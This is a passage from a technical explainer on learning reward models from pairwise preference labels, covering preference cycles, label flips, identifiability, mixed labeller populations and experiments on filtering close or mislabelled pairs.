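| Z over X | 70% | 50% | 41% |

The model now ranks X first, Z second and Y third. It is nearly right about X and Y, but it contradicts the majority on the other two pairs. If labellers had compared Y with Z most often instead, Y would have come first. Whoever chooses which pairs to label therefore also influences the ranking.

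Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation with 16 items, which served as both prompts and responses. A small neural network supplied the true scores, which lay between −1 and 1. One set of labels followed the Bradley-Terry model. For the other set, they shifted wins around circles of three states, so that each state gained as many wins over one neighbour as it lost to the other. This left each state's expected total of wins and the best-fitting scores unchanged, but the choice probabilities no longer met the cycle criterion.

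They then trained networks on each set and averaged the errors over five runs.

| Error | 128 labels | 131,072 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, Bradley-Terry labels | 0.242 | 0.098 |
| Scores, labels with cycles | 0.253 | 0.073 |
| Probabilities, Bradley-Terry labels | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Probabilities, labels with cycles | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The learned scores approached the same target whether or not the labels contained cycles, and the small difference between them at the largest size could be due to chance. The predicted probabilities had a much larger error when the labels contained cycles. That error was still falling slowly at the largest size, so the simulation does not show where it levels off, but the theorem implies that it cannot reach zero. Pukdee and colleagues also prove bounds on how fast errors fall, which depend on the margins and on how well the comparisons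 connect the states.

The simulation was designed to leave the target scores unchanged, so it gives little evidence of how far real preference cycles would distort a ranking. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the winning and losing responses to each prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more common it is among winners than among losers. Some datasets break this independence by creating the winner as an edited version of the loser. Such data deserve suspicion, although their choice probabilities may still meet the criterion.

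### Random flips compress margins

Labels can also depart from the Bradley-Terry model because some of them are simply wrong. Suppose each label has the same chance f of recording the opposite of what the labeller preferred. A true choice probability p then appears in the data as

p′ = (1 − f)·p + f·(1 − p).

When 20% of labels are flipped, a response preferred 90% of the time appears preferred 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and the log odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05.

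| True preference | Recorded preference, 20% flips | True log odds | Recorded log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 80% | infinite | 1.39 |

As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the majority in each pair stays the same, but the margins shrink, and large ones shrink most. Preferences of 99% and 90% are far apart in log odds, but after the flips they differ by only 0.30. Flips also prevent infinite scores once there are enough labels, since even a state that everyone prefers will have some recorded losses.

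Because the compression is uneven, flips can break the cycle criterion even if the true preferences meet it. Suppose labellers truly prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% and A to C 90%. The first two log odds are 1.10 each and sum to 2.20, which equals the third, as required. Flipping 20% of the labels changes the recorded preferences to 65%, 65% and 74%. The first two log odds now sum to 1.24, but the third is 1.05.

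A trainer who knows the flip rate f can correct for it by predicting f + (1 − 2f)·σ(m) instead of σ(m). Christiano and colleagues make a correction of this kind by assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. Random answers at that rate are equivalent to a flip rate of 5%, because half of them match the labeller's preference.

Assuming too high a rate instead exaggerates the margins. With f = 0.2, the 12 of 22 labels for A over B would give a margin of 0.31 rather than 0.18. The 16 of 20 labels for B over C would give an infinite margin, because the model can then predict at most 80%.

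The flip rate cannot be determined from the labels for one pair. A recorded preference of 74% could come from a true preference of 90% with 20% of labels flipped, or from a true preference of 74% with no flips. It could also come from a mixed population in which four-fifths of labellers choose the first state 90% of the time and the rest choose the second state 90% of the time.

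## What the labels can determine with unlimited data

As a trainer collects more labels for a pair, the observed frequency of each choice approaches its probability. With unlimited labels, the trainer would know these probabilities exactly for every labelled pair. A quantity is *identifiable* if these probabilities determine it uniquely. If two sets of scores predict the same probabilities, more labels won't help the trainer choose between them, and the trainer needs an extra assumption or another kind of data.

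Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) analyse this ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by grouping all the reward functions that would produce the same data. They note that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in a group leads to the same result in the intended use. Learned scores can therefore be good enough for training a policy but useless for judging a single state.

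### The constant and the scale

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so the labels never fix the scores' overall level. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that two sets of scores that fit the same probabilities can differ only by a constant on each connected part of the comparison graph. In the running example, A, B, C and D form one part and E forms another. Unlimited labels on the existing pairs would fix every margin among the first four, assuming D sometimes loses to C, but E's score could still be anything.

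For language models, labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links responses to different prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change any predicted preference. It also would not affect best-of-N sampling or the exact solution of the PPO objective, because both choose among responses to a single prompt, but it could change the result of a rule such as "decline to answer if the best response scores below zero". The relative level of a neural network's scores across prompts comes from the network's features and training, not from the labels, even though the scores look comparable.

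The labels also can't determine the scale if the labeller's reliability k is unknown, because in the model σ(k·m) they fix only the product of k and the margin m. B's 80% win rate over C could mean a margin of 1.39 with k = 1, or 2.77 with k = 0.5. If k is the same for all pairs, changing it rescales every margin equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The scale still matters in PPO, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight of the penalty. A rule that withholds an order when the margin is below 0.5 also depends on the assumed k, but a rule based on the predicted choice probability does not.

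### What noisy and noiseless comparisons reveal

Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that receives a reward at each step it takes in an environment. The score of a sequence of steps is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. Labellers compare either *fragments*, which can start anywhere and have any finite length, or whole *trajectories*, which begin at a starting point and continue forever. Noisy labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known k, while noiseless labellers always pick the sequence with the higher score.

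| What labellers compare | What stays free with unlimited labels |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise | Nothing, for steps that can occur |
| Whole trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping |
| Fragments, without noise | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of the rewards |
| Whole trajectories, without noise | At least potential shaping and the scale |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, without noise | Potential shaping and the scale |

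Noisy comparisons of fragments determine even the additive constant in the reward, because labellers can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose score is zero. Christiano and colleagues used clips that don't allow this comparison. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes all their sums equally, so the labels can't determine that constant. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly what comparisons of fragments of restricted length would determine.

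*Potential shaping* moves reward between steps without changing which trajectory is better. For example, a robot might go from a door to a hall and then to a desk, where it stops. The first step earns 0 and the second earns 1, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the score is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Shaping could change the two rewards to 9 and −9, and the score would still be 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9. If shaping also lowers the reward for each step spent waiting in the hall by 1, every trajectory through the hall keeps its old score, however long the robot waits.

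Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so it is harmless for training. But the reward for entering the hall could be 0 or 9, and labels on whole trajectories can't determine which, so we can't read that reward as a judgment of the hall itself.

Comparisons of whole trajectories also give no information about the reward for steps that the agent cannot reach. This matters only if someone deploys the agent in a different environment, where it may reach them. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reachable parts of the two environments differ greatly, the learned reward will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

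Noisy labels are more informative than noiseless ones if errors become rarer as the gap between scores grows, as in Barnett and colleagues' model. Suppose three states have scores of 0, 1 and 3. A noiseless labeller always picks the state with the higher score, so it would give the same labels if the scores were 0, 1 and 1.1. A Bradley-Terry labeller would pick the best state over the second-best 88% of the time with the first scores, but only 52% of the time with the second.

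The order of outcomes alone can be too little for training. If an agent must choose between a guaranteed middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, the right choice depends on how far the middling outcome lies from each of the others. Asking labellers about such lotteries supplies this information even if their answers contain no noise. If someone is indifferent between the middling outcome and a 70% chance of the best (with a 30% chance of the worst), then the middling outcome's score lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best.

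### Why the form of the noise matters

Converting a choice probability into a margin requires a formula for how often labellers choose the worse state at a given margin. In the Bradley-Terry model, probabilities of 90% and 99.9% correspond to margins of 2.20 and 6.91, so the second margin is 3.1 times the first. Thurstone's 1927 model uses normally distributed noise instead, and the same probabilities correspond to margins of 1.28 and 3.09, so the second is only 2.4 times the first.

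Labels can sometimes show which formula is wrong. If labellers prefer one state to a second 90% of the time, and the second to a third 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they prefer the first to the third 98.8% of the time, while Thurstone's model predicts 99.5%. Enough labels comparing the first state with the third would show which prediction is wrong. Without any such labels, both models fit the data perfectly, even though they disagree about the sizes of the margins.

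If a labeller instead chooses the wrong state 10% of the time, however far apart the states are, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to any one pair will give a margin of 2.20, even though the labels determine only the order. The cycle criterion would detect this kind of labeller if all three pairs among three states had labels, but not if the labelled pairs formed a chain.

Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. The same difficulty arises when researchers infer goals from a person's actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that any such method must assume a model of how behaviour follows from preferences, and that no simple model will be completely accurate. Learning that model from the same behaviour still requires assumptions. Skalse and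 Abate cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, who found that a learner biased towards simple explanations will always have degenerate solutions available.

### Labels on segments fix only sums

Labels on clips may not determine how a clip's total reward is divided among its steps. Suppose a hopping robot crouches before every jump, and every clip contains equal numbers of crouches and jumps. Each clip's total is then the same whether the rewards for a crouch and a jump are 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 10 and −9. In general, two sets of step rewards fit the labels equally well if their totals differ by the same amount on every compared clip.

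All these rewards lead to the same behaviour as long as the robot crouches and jumps equally often. But if the crouch has a reward of 10, the robot can earn more reward by crouching without ever jumping. Clips that end between the crouch and the jump would prevent this, because they include the crouch but not the jump. Until the data include such clips, a trainer has reason to trust the scores of whole clips but withhold a score for a crouch alone.

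### Decisions made under uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) also found that harder choices can reveal more, but in its setting the uncertainty is about the facts of a case. A person sees some evidence and makes a single yes-or-no decision, which later turns out to be right or wrong. For instance, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack before knowing whether the patient is having one.

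We want to learn how the doctor weighs the two possible mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell show that a single number c is enough to describe this, where treating a healthy patient has a loss of c and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − c. A doctor who minimises the expected loss treats exactly the patients whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. If we see the doctor treat every patient with a probability of 30% or more and no patient below 20%, c lies between 0.2 and 0.3. A missed heart attack is then between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

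If the evidence always settled the diagnosis, every doctor would treat only the sick patients, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can then estimate c reliably, however many decisions it uses. When some cases are uncertain, the number of decisions needed depends on how many cases have probabilities near c. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their bound guarantees an estimate within 0.05 of c, with 95% confidence, after 74 decisions. If only a tenth as many cases lie near c, the bound requires 738 decisions.

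The decision maker doesn't have to use all the evidence. If we know that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the same number of decisions is enough, as long as enough cases are close calls given those two measurements. If we don't know which evidence the doctor ignores, the proof requires more decisions and another technical condition.

The result assumes that we know how the evidence relates to the correct decision and that people minimise expected cost, though Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not. The result also does not show that split labels are informative, because their doctor always makes the same decision given the same evidence. The closest parallel among comparisons is the lottery, where the person is certain of their preferences but not of the outcome.

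### Mixed populations

The theorems for noisy comparisons treat all labels as coming from one set of scores. Suppose instead that half of the labellers choose response X over response Y 90% of the time, and the other half choose Y over X 90% of the time. The pooled probability of choosing X is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. It would also be 50% if every labeller were indifferent and picked at random. With one anonymous label from each person, the two populations produce the same data, and the Bradley-Terry margin is zero in both.

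The two cases call for different treatment. If everyone is indifferent, a system loses nothing by picking either response. In the divided population, either choice disappoints half of the users, but a system that knows a user's group can pick the response that user prefers 90% of the time. It could not do so if it abstained on the pair because the pooled margin is zero.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) generalizes this problem. It models a labeller who must choose even without a strict preference, and shows that anonymous two-way labels don't contain the information needed to separate such forced choices from stable disagreement between types of people, so a better estimator cannot help. The paper also defines data in which the same person labels a pair more than once. In the example above, two independent answers from one person would match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time in the divided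 population and 50% of the time in the indifferent one.

Annotators can also give matching answers out of habit, such as always clicking the left response. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* does not treat all persistent disagreement as a meaningful difference in values.

Comparing more pairs does not reveal the types either. Suppose half of the people rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair then splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. The compromise that nobody ranks last is Y in the first population and X in the second. Anonymous pairwise labels cannot show which of the two to offer, however many are collected.

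The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), reports the general result that pairwise labels cannot identify the types in a mixed population, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. Complete rankings would distinguish the two populations above, as would pairwise labels that record who gave them, since in the first population anyone who prefers X to Y also prefers Y to Z. The InstructGPT rankings contained such information, but the logistic loss treats each pair from a ranking separately.

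### Attention and reward

Labels can also split evenly because people overlook an important difference. Xing models the log odds of one state over another as

log odds = η + k·Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the labeller would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier k ≥ 0 measures how much attention the labeller gives the comparison. The default η is a bias towards one state regardless of its merits, for instance because it came first or has a familiar format. Both k and η can vary from pair to pair.

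In this model, a near-chance pair may have a small Δ or a small k. The log odds of 0.18 for A over B could come from a reward difference of 0.18 with k = 1, or from a difference of 3.6 with k = 0.05. The second case might occur when one response is fluent but contains a subtle, serious error that most labellers miss. Abstaining would be reasonable in both cases, though for different reasons, but treating the two responses as equally good would be a mistake in the second.

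Xing proves that the labels fit any rewards and any levels of attention if the defaults can take any values. Even without defaults, if attention can vary by pair, the labels fit any rewards that agree with the majority on every labelled pair. In that case, unlimited noisy labels reveal only the order of the rewards, as noiseless labels do.

This conclusion follows from letting every pair have its own attention and default. Stronger assumptions recover some of the lost information. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, only the scale of the rewards is unknown. However, a fit that satisfies the cycle criterion does not prove that there are no defaults. If labellers consistently favour concise answers, for example, the scores will include this preference and fit the labels perfectly.

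Uneven attention can also lead a Bradley-Terry model to the wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, three items P, Q and R have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In one setting, labellers choose P over Q 60% of the time, P over R 60% of the time, and Q over R 88% of the time, because the difference between Q and R is much easier to see. If each pair is compared 100 times, P wins 120 comparisons in total and Q wins 128. The model therefore scores Q above P, although most labellers prefer P.

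Xing looked for such effects in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, after removing ties and rarely compared pairs. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The misfit was only about 0.003 bits per comparison, and the evidence for it was weaker when ties counted as half-wins. Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could also produce the misfit, so we cannot conclude from these votes that attention was the cause.

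Response times may supply information that the labels lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. But the experimenters varied the size of the difference and not how hard it was to notice, so it is unclear whether response times would distinguish two equally good responses from two whose difference is large but hidden.

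### Anchor labels and reward variance

A different way to represent disagreement is to give each response a range of possible rewards. In a *Gaussian reward model*, a response's reward follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, which can be large when people react to the response in different ways. The probability that the first response wins is

Φ[(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)],

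where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise labels cannot fully determine the means and standard deviations. The preference probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. A rule such as "abstain if the standard deviation exceeds 1" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

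With few distinct pairs, the labels leave even more undetermined. For example, three responses have three means and three standard deviations. Fixing the constant and the scale by convention leaves four unknowns, but the responses form only three pairs, so the labels cannot determine all four.

The proposed repair adds labels on single responses. A rater says whether a response exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding each threshold, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

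s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds at −1 and 1, if 2.3% of raters call a response bad, 2.3% call it good and the rest call it normal, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −2, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.5. If 31% call a response bad and 31% call it good, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Pairwise labels would split evenly between two responses of the first kind, and also between two of the second. The anchor labels show that people agree about responses of the first kind and disagree about those of the second.

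These labels do not show why the ratings vary. Stable differences in taste, accidental errors and different ideas of what counts as "good" all increase the standard deviation, and telling these causes apart would again require repeated ratings from the same people.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which annotators had disagreed. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, not from people. The trainers compared the model's score for each response with two cut-offs to produce the anchor labels. The learned standard deviations may therefore partly measure how hard it is to predict another model's score rather than how much people disagree.

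Models trained on MultiPref with anchors chose the better response in 78% to 82% of the pairs in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, compared with 73% for a Gaussian model without anchors and 72% for a Bradley-Terry model. On a second test set, PPE-P, the anchored model with labels from the smaller DeepSeek judge reached 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%. Any gain may come partly from the extra information about quality in the anchor labels, which the models without anchors never received. A simulation with known rewards supports the theory more directly, since the model recovered both the means and the variances with anchors but not without them.

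## How many labels close preferences need, and what dropping them costs

A near-chance pair is as easy to learn as any other if the trainer has unlimited labels. When labels are limited, the difficulty depends on whether the trainer wants to find the preferred state or estimate the margin.

### Finding the preferred state

Suppose a trainer collects n independent labels for a pair and takes the majority's choice as the preferred state. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that the majority is wrong. If the choice probability is p,

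P(wrong majority) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

Keeping this chance below 5% takes about 1.5/(p − ½)² labels, which is 38 labels at a 70% preference, 600 at 55% and about 15,000 at 51%. Halving the distance between p and ½ quadruples the number. The inequality is conservative. A normal approximation gives about 14, 270 and 6,800 labels, but these numbers grow at nearly the same rate as p approaches ½. For A against B, the inequality gives 725 labels at the observed frequency of 12/22, and the trainer has only 22.

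A wrong order also matters less as the preference gets closer to even. If 51% of labellers prefer one state, ranking the other first satisfies 49% of labellers instead of 51%, while with a 70% preference it satisfies 30% instead of 70%. Thousands of extra labels on a 51% pair are therefore rarely worth collecting, unless labellers might have missed something important about one of the states.

### Estimating the margin

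If the first state of a pair won w of n comparisons, the loss at margin m has slope n·σ(m) − w and curvature n·σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). Each label therefore contributes p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p = σ(m). Pukdee and colleagues use this curvature, which statisticians call the *Fisher information* about the margin, in their proofs. A more curved loss separates the best-fitting margin more clearly from nearby values, and the standard error of the margin is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

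Information per label is largest at p = ½. The table's last column gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.1.

| Choice probability | Labels to find the preferred state | Information per label | Labels to estimate the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 15,000 | 0.250 | 400 |
| 55% | 600 | 0.248 | 404 |
| 70% | 38 | 0.210 | 476 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.090 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 7 | 0.010 | 10,101 |

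When the better state wins 99% of the time, a few labels are enough to identify it. Estimating the size of the margin takes many more, because it depends on how often the worse state wins, which happens only about once in 100 labels. When the better state wins 51% of the time, 400 labels are enough to show that the margin is close to zero, but not which state is better, because the margin is only 0.04.

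Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how many labels it takes to estimate the choice probability itself to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The estimate requires 97 labels at a 50% preference and 35 at 90%, which they consider too expensive for a whole dataset. But a 10-point error changes the margin less when the probability is near 50%. Moving from 50% to 60% changes the margin by 0.41, while moving from 89% to 99% changes it by 2.50.

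### Margins and connectivity

Training fits the scores of many states together, so the labels for one pair also help to determine other margins. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound for this situation. They define accuracy as the share of test pairs that the learned scores put in the same order as the true scores. For any threshold t above zero, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least t) − constant × complexity / (t² × connectivity).

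The complexity term is larger for more flexible models and shrinks as the number of labels grows. The proof uses the fact that a learned margin has the right sign if its error is smaller than the true margin. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, and the squared error of the learned margins averages 0.01. Then at most 0.01/0.5² = 4% of pairs can have an error of 0.5 or more, so the accuracy is at least 86%. With a threshold of 0.1, the same calculation allows an error of 0.1 or more on 0.01/0.1² = 100% of pairs, so it guarantees nothing about pairs with margins near 0.1.

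Connectivity is low if two candidate sets of scores can give almost the same margins on the labelled pairs but differ on the test states. If every state has its own score, connectivity corresponds to the *Fiedler value* of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how hard the graph is to split in two. It is zero if the graph is in separate parts, as with E in the running example. The bound also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the network can represent the true scores.

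Widely separated states are easier to order, but their exact margins are harder to estimate. The constant in the bound grows as the least informative possible label becomes less informative. That label carries 0.105 units of information if all scores lie between −1 and 1, but only 0.002 if they lie between −3 and 3.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effects of margin size and connectivity in their simulation with 16 items. Replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order widened the smallest margins, and networks then ordered the pairs more accurately. The gain was largest with few labels and on the pairs that had been closest. The researchers also varied the losing responses, drawing them mostly from the worst or mostly from the best. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.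 Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when margins were large.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Each model was a linear function of features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test pairs came from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with new labels from an existing reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
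|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but higher accuracy than the two safety-related datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity, but four datasets are weak evidence for that explanation. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and slightly smaller margins, yet its accuracy is no lower. Labellers who judge safety may also apply different standards from those who judge general helpfulness, and better coverage of the test pairs would not remove that difference.

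### Convergence rates for neural reward models

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes on the order of N log N comparisons, whereas language-model datasets often have N/2. A network can work with fewer comparisons because it computes scores from shared features.

Sun and colleagues analyse a network whose input is an *embedding*, a list of d numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and response. They bound the error in the predicted choice probabilities, using a Kullback-Leibler divergence with a cap that stops one confident mistake from making the error infinite. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks with the number of labels n as

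n^(−(1 + a)b / [(1 + a)b + d]).

Here b is the smoothness of the true score function, and a, between 0 and 1, describes how rare lopsided pairs are. The share of pairs in which either state wins with probability less than t must be at most a constant times tᵃ. With b = 2, d = 10 and a = 1, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many labels. With a = 0, which allows any number of lopsided pairs, it takes 64 times as many.

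The dimension d matters far more. With d = 100, b = 2 and a = 1, halving the bound takes 67 million times as many labels, and the embeddings of large language models have thousands of dimensions. The theorem shows the scores converge, but it gives no useful sample size for a real reward model. The theorem also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the network is sparse and grows with n in a prescribed way, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss.

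Sun and colleagues convert an error in the preference probability p into an error in the margin by dividing it by p(1 − p). This multiplies the error by 4 when p is 50% and by 101 when p is 99%, so they recommend comparing states with fairly similar scores.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the regret of a policy that always picks the response with the highest learned score. Regret here is the reward lost by not picking the best response. The bound shrinks faster with more labels under a margin condition, which in classification theory limits the share of cases that are nearly even. With n labels, the rate is n^(−b/[(d + 2b)(3 − 2α)]), where α approaches 1 for a "hard margin", the strictest case. If b = 2 and d = 10, halving the bound takes 128 times as many labels as α approaches 1, and about 16,000 times as many at α = 0.5.

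The two guarantees require different data because one concerns estimating margins, which is hard when pairs are lopsided, and the other concerns picking the best response, which is hard when pairs are close.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows the disadvantage of close pairs. They generated ten responses to each prompt and used an existing reward model to supply the true scores and simulate the labellers. When the training pairs contained only the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt, the learned reward model often failed to select better responses. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and comparing them greatly improved the results. Comparing across prompts made much less difference when the same-prompt pairs contained the best and worst responses.

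This is consistent with the high information per label at a preference of one half, because a network learns how features affect the score rather than a separate margin for each pair. Suppose the score is a weight w times a single feature, such as the number of correct facts, and two responses differ by x in that feature. The margin is then wx, and a label carries x²·p(1 − p) of information about w. The information is largest at a margin of about 2.4, which corresponds to a 92% preference, and is close to zero when the responses hardly differ.

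A near-chance pair can also contain large differences that cancel out. Suppose labellers split evenly between a response with two more correct facts and one that is 100 words shorter. Their split shows that they value the two facts about as much as the shorter length. A trainer who drops this pair loses direct evidence about that trade-off.

### What removal does to the fitted scores

In the running example, the margin of A over B has a standard error of 0.37 when estimated from all the labels among A, B and C. The 22 direct comparisons provide 5.45 units of information, and the comparisons with C provide another 1.80. Removing the direct comparisons leaves only those 1.80 units, which doubles the standard error to 0.74.

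| Margin | All labels | Without A–B labels | Without B–C labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| B over C | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Dropping the A–B labels also makes the A–C and B–C margins less certain, because those labels let comparisons of either A or B with C inform both margins. With label counts as edge weights, the Fiedler value for these three states falls from 63 to 23.

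Removing the A–B labels doesn't change the estimated margins here, because those labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When labels don't fit the model, removing a pair changes the estimates. In the earlier example, the preferences were 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 90% for A over C, and the model predicted 68%, 68% and 82%. Without the A–B labels, its predictions match the B–C and A–C preferences exactly, but it predicts 86% for A over B.

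This could be worthwhile if a system needs to get clear preferences right and rarely has to choose between A and B. The same trade-off applies to a network with too little capacity to represent every preference. Dropping close pairs lets it fit the clear ones better, but it then exaggerates margins that the original labels showed to be small.

Filtering is riskier when it depends on which state the label favours. If a trainer deletes only the 10 labels that favoured B over A, the fitted margin rises from 0.18 to 1.47. Flipping those labels instead raises it to 1.89.

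Keeping only unanimous pairs has a similar effect. Suppose every pair has three labels, and each label has a 60% chance of favouring the first state. All three labels favour the first state 21.6% of the time and the second 6.4% of the time. The first state then wins 77% of the unanimous pairs, and the log odds rise from 0.41 to 1.22. Keeping only unanimous sets of three labels triples the log odds of every pair. The ranking stays the same, but the larger scores make PPO's penalty count for a third as much relative to the reward.

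### Filtering experiments

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to score both responses in each training pair. They kept the pairs with the largest score gaps, trained a new reward model on them, and used that model to train a language model with PPO. GPT-4 compared the language model's responses with those labellers had preferred in the test data. The table gives the best result for each method, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

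| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Filtering improved results by 5 to 11 points over training on all pairs. These gains are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several subset sizes. The results for random subsets are inflated in the same way, and one of those subsets beat the full data by more than 4 points. Filtering also raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6% with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model.

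The filtered reward models predicted held-out labels about as accurately as the other models, but they gave a higher average probability to the labellers' choices. Lin and colleagues call this better "calibrated accuracy", but it mainly shows that the margins were larger. Unless the trainers rescaled the scores, larger margins would also have weakened the PPO penalty, which could explain some of the higher win rates.

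Their theoretical argument for the filter is also weak. They compare the loss from a single label with the loss from the true choice probability, and conclude that the difference is smaller for clear pairs. But their formula averages the probability p and the margin m separately, even though one determines the other. For a single pair, the squared difference is (1 − p)²m², which is zero at a margin of 0 and about 0.08 at a margin of 1.39. One label per pair makes the loss noisy, but the errors average out across many pairs.

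Wrong labels are a better explanation. When GPT-4 labeled 512 of the training pairs, its labels matched the originals for fewer than half of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest score gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) separate wrong labels from close preferences more directly in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF data in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result over the ten models. About 25% of training pairs had a negative average, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though they had been trained to score the chosen one higher.

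Wang and colleagues then sorted held-out pairs into groups by this average and compared the original labels with GPT-4's. The two matched for 95.6% of pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group closest to zero, and 16.4% in the lowest. If GPT-4's labels are roughly right, most of the original labels in the lowest group are wrong, while the group near zero consists of close preferences.

They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data.

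| Training pairs, from lowest average to highest | Accuracy on held-out labels |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below chance |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Above chance |

Flipping the labels on the lowest 20% of pairs made those pairs about as useful as ordinary data, so deleting them removes harmful labels but also loses the information in the pairs. The highest 10% was not the best training set, because the model overfitted it.

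Close preferences may still be useful alongside other data, despite the 50% result for the second group. A model trained only on pairs with no clear winner has little chance to learn which features matter, but in a full dataset the same pairs can keep the model's scores for the two options close. Neither paper tests removing only the correctly labelled close pairs, so neither shows that removing them helps.

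There is even less evidence that filtering helps by saving capacity. If it did, the smallest model should gain the most, but in Lin and colleagues' results the 3B model gained about 5 points and the two 7B models about 10 each. The three models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

### Softening labels instead of dropping them

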